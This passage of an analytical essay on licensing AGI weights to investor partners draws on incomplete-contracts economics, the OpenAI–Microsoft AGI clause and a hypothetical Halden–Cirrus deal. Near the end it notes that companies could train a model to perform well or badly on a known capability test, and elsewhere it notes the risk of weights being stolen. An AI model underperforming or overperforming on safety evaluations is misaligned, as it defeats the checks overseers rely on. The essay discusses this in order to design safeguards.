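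Investors demand more in return for accepting such an exclusion as they start to take AGI seriously. Microsoft spent much of 2025 trying to remove the clause, and a new partner today might refuse to sign one. Microsoft's first investment is therefore weak evidence about what a partner would accept now.

Microsoft's later choices are better evidence of what an investor needs. In April 2026 it gave up exclusivity so that OpenAI could no longer cut it off. Hold-up theory predicts this, because Cirrus wants to be sure of its $108 billion and doesn't mind where the money comes from.

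The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that investors need a secure return. The third step of the argument does not follow from this, because a return can come from revenue or shares. Even if a developer could raise the money only by giving away rights to AGI, people who want AGI to arrive later might prefer that it not raise it. Another argument is that, in fairness, a partner that took a large risk deserves a large reward. This is a good reason to pay the partner well, but it doesn't explain why the payment should include AGI.

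### Power as well as income

Critics of partner rights argue that AGI would give its holders power as well as income. Korinek's history of the economy shows how this could happen. Before industrialisation, land was the most valuable thing to own because it was scarce, and most people earned barely enough to live on. Korinek expects machines to multiply without limit after AGI, which would remove that kind of scarcity. But if only two companies may run the best model, permission to run it becomes scarce, much as land once was.

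A company with AGI would also need fewer people to cooperate with its plans. Today, employees who object to a project can refuse to work on it, resign or talk to journalists. A company that could do the same work with copies of a model would face much less of this resistance. A government can tax an AI company's income, but it's harder to tax away this advantage.

Supporters of partner rights reply that a non-exclusive licence spreads power. If Cirrus has AGI as well as Halden, customers have an alternative and each company can expose the other's abuses. This is a strong reply to people who would leave AGI with a single developer. It is weaker if the licensees are a few of the world's largest companies, which already own most of the data centres, and weaker still if they own shares in the developer.

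Each additional holder also adds to the risk of an accident or theft. If each holder independently had a 2 percent chance per year of losing control of the weights, the yearly chance of at least one loss among five holders would be nearly 10 percent. The best number of holders therefore depends on whether one mainly fears that a single company will dominate the world, which favors several holders, or that a dangerous model will escape, which favors one or none.

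### Copies that the developer cannot withdraw

A partner with its own copy of the weights can keep using a system that the developer wants to withdraw. For example, if Halden discovered that its model helps users attack hospital computers, Cirrus might keep running the model because it thinks the evidence is weak or wants six months to move its customers to another one.

The second copy may also make Halden slower to withdraw its model. If Cirrus keeps selling the same model after a withdrawal, many of Halden's customers will move to Cirrus, so Halden will lose sales and the hospitals will be hardly any safer.

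A developer can put safety conditions in a partner's licence, as OpenAI and Microsoft did in October 2025 for models made after AGI. These conditions work best if the licence defines them precisely and the developer can check compliance, for example by inspecting the partner's security.

A second holder can occasionally improve safety. Cirrus might find a fault that Halden missed, or refuse to launch a model that Halden has approved. But Cirrus could do this just as well with testing access, without the right to sell the model.

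### A partner's duties to its shareholders

A developer's governance safeguards don't bind a partner that can use the same model. OpenAI's directors must put the mission first on safety questions, and Anthropic's trust elects most of its board. Microsoft's directors answer to its shareholders, and no nonprofit can stop the company from launching a product.

This objection is easily overstated. Shareholders rarely force a company to launch a particular product, and directors have wide discretion to refuse. A company with many profitable businesses also has more to lose from a disaster than a start-up whose survival depends on its next model. Developers increasingly have ordinary shareholders too, as Anthropic now does.

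The strength of this objection therefore depends on how well the developers' safeguards work. If OpenAI's safety committee can hold back a model for a year, sharing the model with Microsoft gives up a valuable safeguard. If the committee can only delay a launch by a few weeks, there is little difference between the two companies, and the main remaining objection is that more copies of the model would exist.

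### If an AGI had moral status

Another objection would apply even to a perfectly safe AGI. If an AGI had moral status, meaning that its interests mattered for their own sake, perhaps nobody could rightly own it. Some legal scholars treat AI systems as property. Fagan, for example, proposes that an autonomous AI system with no traceable owner should often go to whoever first gains access to it and takes custody. That rule is sensible for abandoned software, but it would be terrible for a being with moral status because it would reward people for capturing it. The objection applies equally to developers, partners and states, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them as the owner. But it does count against licensing the weights, since each licensee could run copies of the system where nobody else could check how they were treated. Moral status need not rule out ownership, however. People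 own animals, whose suffering matters, under laws against cruelty. Objectors would have to show that an AGI is more like a person than an animal, and nobody has yet established that any AI system has moral status.

### Control that depends on events

The parties can agree that control of AGI will move from one to the other when a specified event occurs. *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) studies a deal between an entrepreneur with no money and a wealthy investor. The investor cares only about money, while the entrepreneur also cares about things such as reputation or the satisfaction of seeing the project succeed.

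Hart (2001), in *Financial Contracting*, illustrates the result with an example. An entrepreneur is entitled to 10 percent of a project's cash and would lose a personal benefit worth $100 if the project stopped. If stopping saves $200, the project should stop, because the saving is larger than the loss. The entrepreneur would carry on, because she would gain only $20 from stopping and lose $100. The investor would correctly choose to stop.

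Now suppose stopping saves only $80. The project should continue, but the investor would stop it, because he ignores the entrepreneur's $100. The best contract gives the investor control in the first situation and the entrepreneur control in the second. *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting* (Vauhkonen, 2002) showed that Aghion and Bolton's main result holds only under an additional condition, so this kind of contract is not always best.

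The AGI clause followed the same logic, with OpenAI's mission in place of the entrepreneur's personal benefit. The partner can have broad rights to an ordinary chatbot because the partner's pursuit of profit does little harm there, but control returns to the developer with AGI, where that pursuit might do great harm.

Such a contract needs an event that both sides can verify and, if necessary, prove in court. If they can't verify the event itself, they can use something closely correlated with it, and Goldstein notes in the lecture slides *Financial Contracting* that the result can be almost as good. Hart describes a study of 213 venture capital investments in which investors often gained control if a company's earnings or net worth fell below a set level. Founders might receive a larger share of the profits if a regulator approved their drug or they obtained a patent. Accountants and government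 agencies decide whether these things have happened.

No agency certifies AGI, and neither the profit test nor the judgment of OpenAI's board was a good substitute.

Bolton mentions a theoretical objection by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole that if both parties can see that an event has happened, a well-designed procedure can get them to reveal it, even if a court could not have found out. Such a procedure would help two companies that both knew AGI had arrived but could not prove it. It probably would not have helped Microsoft and OpenAI, which disagreed about what AGI was.

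Venture capital contracts also offer a model for a partner's rights after a great success, when investors usually keep their share of the profits but give up most of their control. Under the old AGI clause, according to Wired's source, Microsoft would have lost its access to AGI and the income from it. A clause that ended only the access would have been closer to that practice, and Microsoft would have had less reason to fight it.

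People who stand to lose a lot from an event are also tempted to interfere with it. Hart points out that an entrepreneur who expects investors to replace her after a success may make the company look less successful, even by wasting money. Similarly, a partner that would lose everything when the developer reaches AGI has a reason to withhold computing power just before then.

### Licences between all and nothing

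Between a full licence to AGI and no rights at all, there are several intermediate designs.

| Design | What the partner gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Full use of the technology until a set date | AGI may arrive before the date |
| Capped return | Income up to a limit | The cap does not restrict how the partner uses the model |
| Right to suspend | Use of the model until the developer calls a halt | The developer may suspend a competitor for commercial reasons |
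| Income without weights | A share of revenue, and access on the developer's terms | The partner's products depend on the developer |
| Capability trigger | Full use until a model passes a set test | Both companies may try to influence the test |

A **fixed term** is the easiest to enforce, because nobody can dispute the date. It has to be long enough for the partner to recover its money. If Cirrus earned $18 billion a year from its licence, it would take more than five and a half years to recover $100 billion, so it would refuse a five-year term and accept a six-year one. But neither company knows when AGI will arrive. If Halden built it by the end of the second year, Cirrus could use it without restriction for the remaining four years of a six-year term.

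A **capped return** has to be high enough to make up for the risk of failure. Microsoft's return was capped at about seven times its investment. If it would receive either the full amount or nothing, it needed about a one-in-seven chance of success to break even on average. OpenAI's first outside investors, whose cap was 100 times, needed only a one-in-a-hundred chance. Such a cap leaves most of the value of AGI to other people, but it limits only what the developer pays the investor, so Microsoft could still have earned any amount by using OpenAI's models in its own products.

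A **right to suspend use** directly addresses the problem of copies. The developer is the natural holder because it usually knows the most about the model, but it also competes with its partner. One solution is to require Halden to stop its own sales of the model whenever it suspends Cirrus, so that Halden would also lose sales in a false alarm. The licence could also limit a suspension to, say, 30 days unless independent experts extended it. Halden should probably owe compensation only for suspensions made in bad faith, because having to pay for every suspension might make it hesitate when the evidence was alarming but incomplete.

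The right would still be only a promise, binding Cirrus but not anyone who stole the weights from it. Halden could make the clause more effective by encrypting the weights and giving Cirrus a key that expired every month. Cirrus would worry about losing its key in a commercial dispute, so the two might have a third party hold the keys.

A partner could receive **income without weights**, meaning a share of the income from AGI without access to its weights. Hart and Moore distinguish between controlling an asset and being entitled to its profits. One company can buy a share of another's profits by contract, and needs ownership only if it wants control. In the worked example, a revenue share worth $108 billion would persuade Cirrus to invest just as well as a licence would. The cloud companies that sell access to Claude have roughly this arrangement.

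Under this design, a cloud company that hosts the model has a copy of the weights in its data centres, so the contract has to forbid it from using them for anything except hosting. If the partner builds its own products on the model, the developer could later raise the price or cut off access, which is hold-up again. A guaranteed price and a long notice period would remove most of that risk without giving the partner the right to keep a dangerous model running.

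A **capability trigger** depends on whether a system can do something specific, such as break into a well-defended network without help, rather than on whether it is AGI. Google DeepMind already uses critical capability levels this way internally. Under a licence with such a trigger, a model that reached the specified level might have to stay in the developer's own data centres, or the partner might have to meet stricter security standards before receiving it.

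Companies could still train a model to do well or badly on a known test, so outside testers would need to write new tests regularly. Companies would have less reason to do this if the trigger changed only who holds the weights, not the payments. Cirrus would keep its revenue share whatever the result, and Halden would gain no money by passing the test early. Cirrus could still lose sales of its own products, but its losses would be far smaller than Microsoft's would have been under the AGI clause.

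A trigger also has to survive renegotiation. Bolton cites a study finding that companies renegotiate over 90 percent of long-term corporate debt before it falls due. Within six months of announcing their expert panel, Microsoft and OpenAI left it with almost nothing to decide. They were free to do this because nobody else was a party to the contract. If a capability trigger is meant to protect the public, someone outside the two companies, such as a regulator or an independent nonprofit, needs the right to stop them from deleting it.
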